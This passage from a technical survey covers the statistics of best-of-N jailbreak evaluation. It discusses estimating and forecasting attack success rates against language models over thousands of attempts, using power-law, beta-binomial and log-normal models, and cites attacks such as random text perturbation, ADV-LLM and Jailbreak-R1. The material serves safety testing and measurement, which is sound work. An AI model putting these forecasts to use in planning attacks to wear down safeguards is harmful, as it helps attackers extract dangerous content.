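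How p is estimated for problems with no recorded successes can visibly change a published curve. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) examines public data in which a Llama 3 model failed all 10,000 recorded attempts on each of 87 programming problems out of 140. Setting p to zero for those 87 problems gives an average survival (the chance that every attempt fails) of 71.3% at 1,000 attempts. Estimating every p as (c + ½)/(n + 1), where c is the number of successes in n recorded attempts, gives 67.8%. This is a standard correction that never produces an estimate of zero.

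### Stopping at the first success

The estimates so far require the tester to fix n in advance. Many attack programs stop at the first success instead, which saves money but makes the number of attempts depend on the results. If the first success comes on attempt T, the record shows one success in T attempts, and 1/T looks like a natural estimate of p. Its average value is

The sum of (1/t) × (1 − p)^(t − 1) × p over t = 1, 2, 3, and so on is −p × ln p / (1 − p).

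If testers stop at the first success, on attempt T, and estimate p as 1/T, their estimates average 4.7% when p = 1%, almost five times too high. Lucky early successes cause most of the error. One tester in a hundred succeeds on the first attempt and estimates p at 100%, which adds a full percentage point to the average. The only unbiased estimate of p from T alone is 1 if T = 1 and 0 otherwise, which is useless in practice. If testers instead continue to the second success, on attempt S, then 1/(S − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

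Estimates of ASR@k have the same error if a tester uses T as n in the combinatorial formula. If p = 1%, k = 10, and any success within ten attempts counts as 100%, the estimate averages 27%, while the true value is 9.6%.

Testers can still estimate ASR@k from records that stop at the first success, but they need a different calculation. If T is the attempt on which a request first succeeds, ASR@k is the probability that T is at most k. The share of requests broken by attempt k is therefore an unbiased estimate of ASR@k for every k up to the budget. It is noisier than an estimate from full records, because each request supplies only one value of T.

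If some runs end before the request succeeds, for a reason such as cost, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics can include them. For each attempt, it calculates the fraction of requests still being tried that do not succeed. Multiplying these fractions together gives the survival rate, the estimated share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests succeed within ten attempts, that the tester then abandons 30 of the other 80, and that 10 of the remaining 50 succeed by attempt 20. Survival at 20 attempts is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so ASR@20 is 36%. Counting the abandoned requests as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 43%. The method works only if the reason for abandoning a run is unrelated to how likely the request was to succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of illicit help from AI agents, uses the method to plot survival against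 the number of attack strategies tried.

### Uncertainty in requests and in attempts

Testers often produce ASR@k curves by simulation: they draw k attempts at random from each record, note whether any succeeded, and repeat thousands of times. The result approaches the combinatorial estimate when they draw without replacement, and the plug-in estimate, which is biased, when they draw with replacement. The repetitions add no information beyond the c successes and n attempts in each record, and agreement among them doesn't measure how uncertain the estimate is.

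That uncertainty has two parts. Another set of attempts on the same requests would give different counts, and another set of requests would have different success rates. If the requests are independent draws from a wider population, the variance of the average over M requests is

(variance of the true rates between requests + average variance from the attempts) / M.

More attempts per request reduce only the second term, so the tester needs more requests to reduce the first. Someone who cares only about the fixed test set can ignore the first term, but then the result gives no information about other harmful requests.

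Treating every attempt as a separate request is a common error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard error of the mean success rate was 7.3 percentage points when they accounted for the grouping of attempts by task and 2.5 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results, Chandrahas (2026) cites earlier work showing that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that assumes independence.

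The usual remedy is a bootstrap over requests, which repeatedly draws M requests from the test set with replacement, keeps all n outcomes of each, and recalculates the average. The spread of these averages reflects both the choice of requests and the noise in the attempts, because the recorded outcomes already contain that noise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on business tasks, resamples tasks this way and keeps all 20 outcomes for each. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 27 of 40 scenarios. If the scenarios stand for a wider population, the standard error of that rate is about 7 percentage points, so the rate is less precise than the total of 8,000 attempts makes it look.

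The bootstrap fails when every request has the same result. If no attempt succeeded on any request, every resample also contains no successes, and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns against reading such an interval as proof of certainty. The upper limits for zero successes work better in that case.

### Recorded attempts and new attacks

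The combinatorial estimate is exactly the share of all selections of k recorded attempts that contain a success, however those attempts were produced. It can also be used to estimate the probability that a new attack with k attempts succeeds, but that estimate is unbiased only if the recorded and new attempts are independent draws with the same p. *Cortex* makes this distinction when it applies the estimator to attack success.

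Suppose a safety filter is down for part of a test, so that attempts 41 to 50 out of 100 succeed and all the others fail. For k = 10, the estimate is 67%, because 67% of all selections of ten attempts contain a success. But an attacker makes attempts one after another, and only 19 of the 91 runs of ten consecutive attempts in this record (21%) include a success. The estimate is about three times as high because it ignores the order of the attempts, which in this test puts all the successes together.

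The formula gives a number even when its inputs are not separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues report this misuse with unit tests, which raised the average pass@5 from 0.04 to 0.97 in their simulated benchmark. Attacks that learn from earlier refusals raise a similar problem because their chance of success changes between earlier and later attempts. *Cortex* counts an adaptive attack of several passes as one trial. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their model, which requires fresh attempts with a fixed p.

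When k exceeds n, the combinatorial formula cannot even describe the record, because k attempts cannot be selected from n. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no other unbiased estimate exists in this case. The expected value of any estimate from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. Singh and Singh accordingly call the formula "a design-based estimate, not an extrapolation model". A tester who wants a figure for a larger budget has to assume something about how success rates vary across requests, especially close to zero.

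## The view that success follows a power law that can be extrapolated

Researchers most often use a power law to extrapolate success rates to larger numbers of attempts. They justify this with a pattern that recurs across models and tasks, and with a mathematical account of which populations of requests produce that pattern. Forecasts based on the power law have come within a few percentage points of the measured result.

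### A straight line on logarithmic axes

Hughes and colleagues plotted how the success rate on their 159 requests grew over as many as 10,000 attempts. They took the negative logarithm of ASR@k and used logarithmic scales on both axes. For most of the models they attacked, the points fell close to a straight line, which on such axes means a power law:

−ln(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b).

The left side is 0 if every request breaks, and it grows without limit as ASR@k approaches 0. When most requests break, it nearly equals survival. At an ASR@k of 90%, it is 0.105 and survival is 0.100. The law therefore implies that survival eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast it falls. With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left side.

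In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that Brown and colleagues had already found the same pattern outside attacks, in language models that made repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also fitted the law to the text attacks of Hughes and colleagues. Three of their curves give these success rates at 10,000 attempts.

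| Model | a | b | Fitted curve | Measured by Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 91% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 55% | 50% |

All three curves end two to five points too high, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot. Hughes and colleagues describe the slopes as consistent for many models, although the six slopes that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted range from 0.26 to 0.49.

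Hughes and colleagues tested how well the power law forecasts by fitting it to only the first 1,000 attempts, then extrapolating to 10,000 attempts for text requests and 7,200 for requests in images or speech. The forecasts missed the final success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech), which is respectable for an extrapolation of up to tenfold. But where the final success rate was high, the forecasts were consistently too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test.

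Part of this error may come from how Hughes and colleagues built their curves. Their attack stopped at the first success, so the record of a broken request is a run of failures followed by one success. To smooth the curve, they drew attempts from each record in random order and averaged 100 such reorderings. On average, reordering moves the success earlier, which raises the estimated success rate at small k but leaves it unchanged at the end of the record. The line is therefore too flat, and forecasts made from it are too low. The effect is largest where many requests break, which is where the forecasts were too low. They also tried a modified resampling method to reduce the underprediction.

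### Why the average behaves differently from its parts

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the power law is odd. For a single request, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This shrinks by the same factor with every attempt, which in the long run is far faster than any power law. On logarithmic axes it curves downward ever more steeply, yet the average over all requests looked like a straight line, as a power law does.

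They plotted the success of each request separately and found exponential curves in both the mathematics and jailbreak data. The plot illustrates the formula but hardly tests it, because the combinatorial estimate they used depends only on the number of attempts and successes and gives a nearly exponential curve for almost any record.

The explanation lies in how success rates vary between requests. Let f(p) be the density of per-attempt success rates in the population of requests. Survival for the whole population is then the average of the single-request survivals:

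survival at k = E[(1 − p)^k] = ∫ (1 − p)^k × f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

This is the mixture formula. It assumes only conditional independence.

A constructed test set shows how exponential curves can add up to a power law. Suppose half of the requests have p = 10%, a quarter have p = 1%, an eighth have p = 0.1%, and so on without end.

| Attempts | Survival | Part from requests with p of 1% or more | Part from requests with p of 0.1% or less |
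|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.9% | 40.0% | 24.9% |
| 100 | 32.9% | 9.2% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 0.001% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 0% | 8.2% |

Average survival halves each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, which is a power law with b = 0.30, although no single request follows this pattern. After k attempts, almost all requests with p well above 1/k have broken, and almost all with p well below 1/k remain intact. Average survival is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k, and here that share halves each time 1/k falls by a factor of ten.

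Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that near p = 0 the density has the form C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For large k, only requests with very small p survive, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The mixture formula becomes

survival at k ≈ C × ∫ p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp.

Substituting u = kp takes k out of the integral:

survival at k ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) × e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

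The last integral, over u from 0 to infinity, does not depend on k. It is the gamma function Γ(b), which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For example, Γ(5) is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The shape of the density away from zero does not affect the exponent.

Their second theorem is the converse. If survival follows a power law with exponent b, then the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1), under mild conditions such as no requests having p exactly zero and the density not oscillating wildly close to zero. So an observed power law, if it really continues, can be used to infer the shape of the hard tail. The share of requests with a success rate below x is then proportional to x^b. With b = 0.3, about half as many requests have p below 0.01% as below 0.1%.

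If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and survival is exactly 1/(k + 1). If every request has the same p, survival follows the exponential curve instead of a power law. Survival also ends up falling exponentially whenever all success rates stay above some positive minimum, because the easiest requests break early and the hardest ones then break at an exponential rate.

This explains a known exception, in which success grew faster than any power law when Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request was eventually jailbroken within the budget, so the model had no tail of near-impossible requests to slow the average down. In the constructed test set, if the groups ended at p = 0.1%, survival at 10,000 attempts would be about 0.001% instead of 8.2%. However, this explanation depends on the verdicts being correct. Hughes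 and colleagues removed false alarms by hand and report a success rate of 94% for a Llama model of this size, and the remaining 6% would be a tail of some kind.

The theorem doesn't explain why success rates should have a density like p^(b−1). Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. Benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about data that show a striking pattern. Neither guarantees that other data will have this density, and the second is a reason for caution, since published results may overrepresent power laws.

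### When success rates follow a Beta distribution

To turn the mixture formula into a forecast, a tester has to choose a form for f(p). The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β, and the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

The constant B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability 1. Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so by the theorem survival should follow a power law with exponent α.

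The exact result takes one step. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

survival at k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)).

As k grows, the ratio Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) approaches k^(−α). For large k, therefore,

survival at k ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

Comparing this with the law of Hughes and colleagues gives b = α, with a approximately equal to the constant in square brackets. Feng and colleagues calculate that for α below 1 and β below 2, this approximation changes ASR@k by less than about one percentage point once k reaches 20. Only two of the twelve cases they tested fall in that range. For larger β, the approximation needs either a larger k or their correction, which replaces k with k + β + (α − 1)/2.

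If j attempts on a randomly chosen request have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance is 9.1% for the first attempt, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because the easy requests have already broken and a request still intact after 1,000 attempts is probably a hard one, not because the model has become more resistant. Once j is large, the chance is roughly α/j, and this decline in proportion to 1/j produces a power law. A larger α means that surviving requests break sooner, so ASR@k climbs towards 100% faster.

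The Beta distribution also gives no weight to p = 0, so it implies that every request will eventually break, which a tester may not want to assume. Hughes and colleagues similarly suggested, based on their straight lines, that the attack might eventually break any request, but they said this needed confirmation at larger budgets. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable and the rest follow a Beta distribution, so ASR@k levels off below 100%.

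### Fitting success rates instead of the curve

Hughes and colleagues estimated the exponent by fitting a line to the aggregate curve. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual requests and calculated the curve from it. Their method groups together the requests with no recorded success and assumes their success rates lie between 0 and 1/n. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line. Fitting a line required 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling to reach the same accuracy.

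On real data, where nobody knows the true exponent, the two methods agreed closely for mathematics problems and less closely for jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak estimates differ because those attacks stopped at the first success.

Kazdan and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, criticise both methods. Ordinary regression assumes independent, equally precise points, which the points on an ASR@k curve are not. A more basic problem is that a power law describes large k, while a tester with a small budget sees only small k. Kazdan and colleagues give the case of survival as a sum of two power laws, in which the larger term falls faster. Suppose that

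survival at k = 0.95 × k^(−0.5) + 0.05 × k^(−0.1).

Up to 100 attempts, the first term dominates, and survival falls from 100% to 12.7%. Extending a straight line through those two values on logarithmic axes gives a survival of 0.2% at a million attempts. The correct figure is 1.4%, almost seven times as high, because by then the slow second term accounts for nearly all the remaining survival.

They object to the earlier distributional method because it sorts success rates into bins before fitting. In a test on evenly spread success rates, the fitted distribution put too much weight near zero. On real data, the method consistently underestimated success at large k.

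Kazdan and colleagues prefer to work directly with the recorded counts. If a request's success rate comes from a Beta distribution and the attempts are independent given that rate, the probability of c successes in n attempts is

P(c) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β).

This is the beta-binomial model. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all requests and chooses the α and β that maximize the product. Putting these values into the survival formula gives ASR@k for any k.

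When a request has no successes (c = 0), the formula reduces to the probability under the Beta model that all n attempts fail, so the request counts as evidence that p is low without forcing p to be zero. Fitting a Beta density directly to the success shares c/n would fail for such a request, because p^(α−1) is infinite at p = 0 when α is below 1.

Requests may also have different numbers of attempts, because each contributes its own n and c. The number may even depend on earlier results. If the choice of where to try next depends only on past outcomes, it multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every α and β, so the maximum stays at the same values. The method can therefore also use records that stop at the first success, which bias the simpler estimates.

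### Spending attempts on the hardest requests

Since requests with p close to zero determine success at large k, attempts on easy requests are mostly wasted. Kazdan and colleagues derive the best allocation for a simplified estimator and a tester who somehow knows every p. The number of attempts on each request should be proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k−1)),

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To forecast 1,000 attempts, the tester would concentrate on requests with a success rate around 0.05% and spend almost nothing on those at 1%.

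A real tester doesn't know p, so Kazdan and colleagues choose each attempt using only the results so far. At every step, their program finds the requests with the fewest successes and, among those, tries one with the fewest attempts. It therefore cycles through all the requests, sets each one aside after its first success, and returns to them only once every request has succeeded. If some requests never succeed, all the remaining attempts go to them.

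The team tested this rule combined with the beta-binomial model on mathematics problems, programming problems and jailbreaks, with three to six models for each. They used 10,000 attempts in total, about 80 per request, to forecast success at budgets of up to 1,000 attempts, and compared these forecasts with records of 10,000 attempts per request. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the other methods across models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

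The regression in Kazdan and colleagues' comparison often predicted success rates above 100%. Their formula for it makes ASR@k itself a power of k, which can exceed 1, whereas the law of Hughes and colleagues cannot give a rate above 100%. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the regression's poor performance is weak evidence against the original law. The origin of the jailbreak data is also unclear. Kazdan and colleagues describe the data as AdvBench prompts with 10,000 attempts each and credit them to Hughes and colleagues, whose main experiments used HarmBench and stopped at the first success.

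The benefit of the allocation rule is also uncertain. Kazdan and colleagues write that on their real data they could not separate it from the benefit of the better model, so the evidence comes from artificial problems. In one test, they drew 64 success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and allowed only 256 attempts in total to forecast success at 1,000 attempts. The typical errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

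| Fitting method | Equal attempts per problem | Extra attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned distribution | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An even spread is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the beta-binomial model had the right form by construction. The rule helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. It made little difference when most problems were hard, because there were few easy problems to take attempts from.

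Even unlimited data would not guarantee a correct forecast. Kazdan and colleagues prove that as the number of attempts on a fixed set of requests grows, their estimate converges to the prediction of the best-fitting Beta distribution. They note that this prediction may differ from the true success rate if no Beta distribution describes the requests well.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

The most direct test on jailbreaks comes from Feng and colleagues, who work at the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research and collected new data. They call their method SABER. It estimates α with the beta-binomial model and then uses a shortcut to avoid relying on β. For large k, survival is a constant times k^(−α), and the same constant applies at n attempts. Dividing one expression by the other removes it:

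ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

This formula is called anchored because it ties the forecast to the success rate already measured at n. Suppose that 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and that α = 0.4. Of the 30% that fail, (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 40%, should still fail after 1,000 attempts. That is 12% of all requests, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is 88%. With α = 0.2 it would be 81%, and with α = 0.5 it would be 91%. Feng and colleagues write in one place that a small α means rapid growth, but their equations imply the opposite.

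The experiment used the 159 HarmBench requests and twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, from three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. The first attack makes random changes to the text, as Hughes and colleagues did. The second, ADV-LLM, is a language model trained to write additions to a request, and the third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to rewrite it. For each combination, the team made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and repeated this five times.

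Across the twelve combinations, the anchored formula missed by 1.66 percentage points on average and the plug-in estimate by 12.04. The six results for the judge supplied with HarmBench were:

| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1000 | Plug-in forecast | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
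| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The plug-in estimate is a weak baseline here. It forecasts 0% for a request with no successes in 100 attempts, and at least 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%, for a request with one or more. Its average forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first 100. Its error of 12 points is the average growth between 100 and 1,000 attempts, so assuming no growth would have been equally inaccurate. Fitting a line, as Hughes and colleagues did, is a fairer comparison. Feng and colleagues included it as a variant of their method, and the anchored formula was more accurate in both settings where they compared the two.

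An average error of 1.66 points is still impressive, although several combinations were so close to 100% that a large error was hardly possible. Near 100%, a small error in points can also be a large relative error in survival. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama, forecast survival was 3.6% and measured survival was 1.3%. The largest error in points was for random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini with the other judge, where the forecast success rate was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and only two were too high, so the underestimation that Hughes and colleagues encountered is smaller but remains. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to later work.

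The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 71% of the surviving requests intact at the lowest α and less than 4% at the highest, so an exponent estimated for one combination of attack, model and judge does not predict the exponent for another. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests almost always or almost never broke. The forecasts were still fairly accurate in those cases, probably in part because the anchored formula starts from a measured success rate and uses the Beta distribution only for the growth beyond it.

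Such a forecast is more accurate with more attempts per request and with more requests. When the team raised the number of recorded attempts from 50 to 200 per request, the average error at 1,000 attempts fell from 2.3 to 1.3 points. When they kept 100 attempts per request but used only 40 of the 159 requests, the error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In simulations with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave estimates of α and β almost as precise as 1,000 did, so beyond that point only more requests help. The team calculates that, for a fixed total of 10,000 attempts and α = 0.4, about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests would give the most precise estimate of α.

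A tester can also turn the anchored formula round and ask how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate t:

k ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − t)]^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues tried this with 200 recorded attempts per request and a target of 95%. They forecast 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these is far beyond the 200 recorded attempts. Longer forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in α, because α appears as 1/α in the exponent. In the earlier example, with ASR@100 = 70% and α = 0.4, an attacker would need about 8,800 attempts per request to reach 95%. With α = 0.3 the attacker would need about 39,000, and with α = 0.5, 3,600.

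Sampling error alone can produce differences of nearly this size. If the true values are α = 0.4 and β = 4, an estimate of α from 159 requests has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the tester knows every request's success rate exactly. The 95% interval for α then runs from about 0.33 to 0.47. Over that range, the forecast for ASR@1000 varies only from 86% to 90%, but the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 95% varies from about 4,500 to 23,000.

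## The view that there is no fixed power law

The forecasts in the previous section assume that one exponent holds from the recorded attempts to the forecast budget. Two papers dispute this. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that under strong attacks survival eventually falls exponentially. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent keeps rising slowly as attempts accumulate, and that the exponential phase appears only because test sets contain few requests.

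The three laws differ most clearly in the local exponent, the steepness of the survival curve on logarithmic axes at a given k. If the local exponent is 0.5, then 1% more attempts reduce survival by about 0.5%. A pure power law has the same local exponent at every k.

### A floor under the success rates

Halder and colleagues start from the mixture formula, in which each request has its own p, and add a condition on the safest requests. Let p_min be the lowest success rate that requests in the population approach, and let μ = −ln(1 − p_min). A request at this floor survives k attempts with probability e^(−μk). The condition is that the share of requests whose chance of failing a single attempt comes within a fraction ε of the highest possible is about A × ε^ν when ε is small, where A and ν are constants. It follows that for large k

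survival at k ≈ A × Γ(ν + 1) × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

This follows from writing the chance that one attempt fails as e^(−μ) × (1 − ε), so the chance that all k attempts fail is e^(−μk) × (1 − ε)^k. The factor e^(−μk) is the same for every request, so it can be taken outside the average over requests. Averaging the other factor, (1 − ε)^k, is the same calculation that produced the power law in the previous section, with ε in place of p.

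If μ = 0, some requests have a chance of success per attempt arbitrarily close to zero, and survival follows a power law with exponent ν. If μ is above 0, every request has at least some minimum chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. A small ν means that many requests have a chance of success close to the minimum.

The local exponent under this law is ν + μk. With ν = 0.3 and μ = 0.001, it is 0.4 at 100 attempts, 1.3 at 1,000 and 10.3 at 10,000, so a curve that looks like a power law for the first hundred attempts can fall much more steeply later. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived the special case ν = 1. They showed that if the density of success rates is proportional to 1/p between a positive minimum p_min and some maximum, survival falls like (1 − p_min)^k / k.

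Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, drawing many answers to each prompt and using a Mistral model as the judge. Success grew slowly, as a power law predicts, when they sent the requests without adversarial text, but it could grow much faster when they added text from automated attacks. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, departed clearly from the power law under attack, while GPT-4.5 stayed close to it. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes similar behaviour in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and on both AdvBench and HarmBench. The paper's proposed explanation is that a strong attack on a weakly protected model raises the success rate of every request, including those the model resists most, whereas a weaker attack barely changes the rate for some requests.

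The straight line for GPT-4.5 shows only that any floor μ is far below 1/k for the values of k tested, not that μ is exactly zero. With ν = 0.3 and a floor of one success in 100,000 attempts, the local exponent would still be only 0.4 at 10,000 attempts.

### Success rates that differ by factors

Biroli assumes, by analogy with physics, that success rates are log-normal, meaning that ln p follows a normal distribution across requests. The survival curve for one answer per perturbation then depends on only two parameters: m, the mean of ln(1/p), and s, its standard deviation. The median success rate is e^(−m). The Beta model of Feng and colleagues also has two parameters, so Biroli's curve is no more flexible.

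Survival is again roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k, or ln(1/p) above ln k. For a log-normal distribution, that share is the area under a normal curve more than (ln k − m)/s standard deviations above the mean. If the median success rate is 1% and s = 2, this share is 50% at k = 100, 12.5% at 1,000, 1.1% at 10,000 and 0.03% at 100,000. Successive tenfold increases in k divide the share by about 4, 12 and 39, whereas a power law would divide it by the same number each time.

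The area beyond x standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). The logarithm of survival is therefore about −(ln k − m)²/(2s²), which on logarithmic axes is a parabola instead of a line. Its steepness gives

local exponent ≈ (ln k − m) / s².

Biroli's full calculation replaces the sharp cut at 1/k with the chance e^(−kp) that a request survives, then approximates the average by the requests that contribute most to it. The result is

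local exponent ≈ W/s² + W / (2(1 + W)²),

where W is the number that solves W × e^W = s² × k × e^(−m). For very large k this again grows like ln k / s². A wide spread of success rates therefore makes the exponent rise slowly, and over a short range it can pass for a constant.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, gives a theorem with two cases. The first restates the power-law result of Schaeffer and colleagues. In the second, the density of success rates near zero is at most a constant multiple of e^(−c/p^a), with c and a positive constants, and survival falls faster than any power of k. A log-normal density lies between the two cases because, as p approaches zero, it vanishes faster than any power of p but more slowly than that exponential bound.

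| Success rates near zero | Local exponent at large k |
|---|---|
| Density like p^(b−1) | Constant, equal to b |
| Log-normal | Grows like ln k |
| Density like e^(−c/p^a) | Grows like k^(a/(1+a)) |
| None below a positive minimum | Grows in proportion to k |

### From 100 perturbations to 10,000

Biroli fitted his model to five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested long forecasts on two of them, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. He used 400 requests from AdvBench. He fitted the model on up to 100 perturbations per request and tested the forecasts against a separate run of 10,000 perturbations per request. Two automated judges scored the answers. On the 3B model's main data, the lenient judge rated 4.4% of answers unsafe and the strict judge 0.3%.

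The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of survival, for forecasts beyond 100 perturbations.

| Model | Verdicts | Log-normal model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Lenient judge | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3B | Strict judge | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 3B | Both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B | Lenient judge | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 7B | Strict judge | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 7B | Both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.15 |

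An error of 0.09 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2, and errors of 0.22 and 0.29 mean factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A power law fitted to the same 100 perturbations did worse than the Beta model in most cases, with errors from 0.15 to 1.30.

Biroli also fitted the models to a random half of the requests and forecast survival for the other half. Under the stricter verdicts, the errors were 0.02 to 0.07 for his log-normal model and 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta model. With the lenient judge on the 3B model, both did badly (0.46 and 0.59) because one or two hard requests determined the end of each half's curve. On a different set of 200 requests from HarmBench, again with the lenient judge, the errors were 0.11 for the log-normal model, 0.19 for the Beta model and 0.78 for the power law.

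His most striking evidence against a fixed exponent comes from the 3B model with the lenient judge. Its local exponent rose from 0.1 at two perturbations to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off. The early part of this rise is weak evidence. When most requests are hard, survival barely falls at first, so the local exponent of any mixture starts near zero. The Beta model's exponent rises too, and levels off at α only once k is much larger than β. By the upper end of the tested range, a single request had begun to dominate the curve.

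The 7B model gives better evidence because no single request accounted for more than half of its survival before 5,000 perturbations. Its local exponents follow.

| Perturbations | Measured, lenient judge | Measured, strict judge | Log-normal fit, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

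A Beta model that matched the first two measured values would have an exponent that levels off at about 0.6 for the lenient judge and 0.4 for the strict one, but the measured exponents went well past both. Biroli's law isn't exact either, since his fitted constants for the lenient judge imply an exponent between 1.1 and 1.2 at 3,000 perturbations, where the measured value was 0.89. The exponent kept rising, but more slowly than a log-normal distribution predicts.

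### The hardest request in a finite test set

The formulas for mixtures describe an infinite population of requests, but a real test set has a few hundred. Its average survival is a sum of finitely many exponentials, and the one that decays slowest dominates after enough attempts. In a test set of three requests with success rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the dominant term comes from the request with a rate of 0.001.

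| Attempts | Average survival | Part due to the hardest request | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 44% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 71% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | over 99.9% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.000015 | 100% | 10 |

By 1,000 attempts the two easier requests have almost certainly broken, so average survival is about one third of the hardest request's survival, 0.999^k, and falls exponentially from there. Adding a fourth request with p = 0.0001 would raise average survival at 10,000 attempts from 0.000015 to 0.09, about 6,000 times as much. The steep drop in the three-request curve therefore can't be used to predict the curve for a larger collection of requests.

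Biroli argues that this happened in his data. With the lenient judge, the hardest of the 400 requests for the 3B model succeeded about once in 111 attempts. The measured curve followed his law up to roughly that many attempts, then departed from it as the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. The break came earlier in smaller random subsets of the requests. With the strict judge, his law predicts a break at about 20,000 perturbations, beyond the end of the test.

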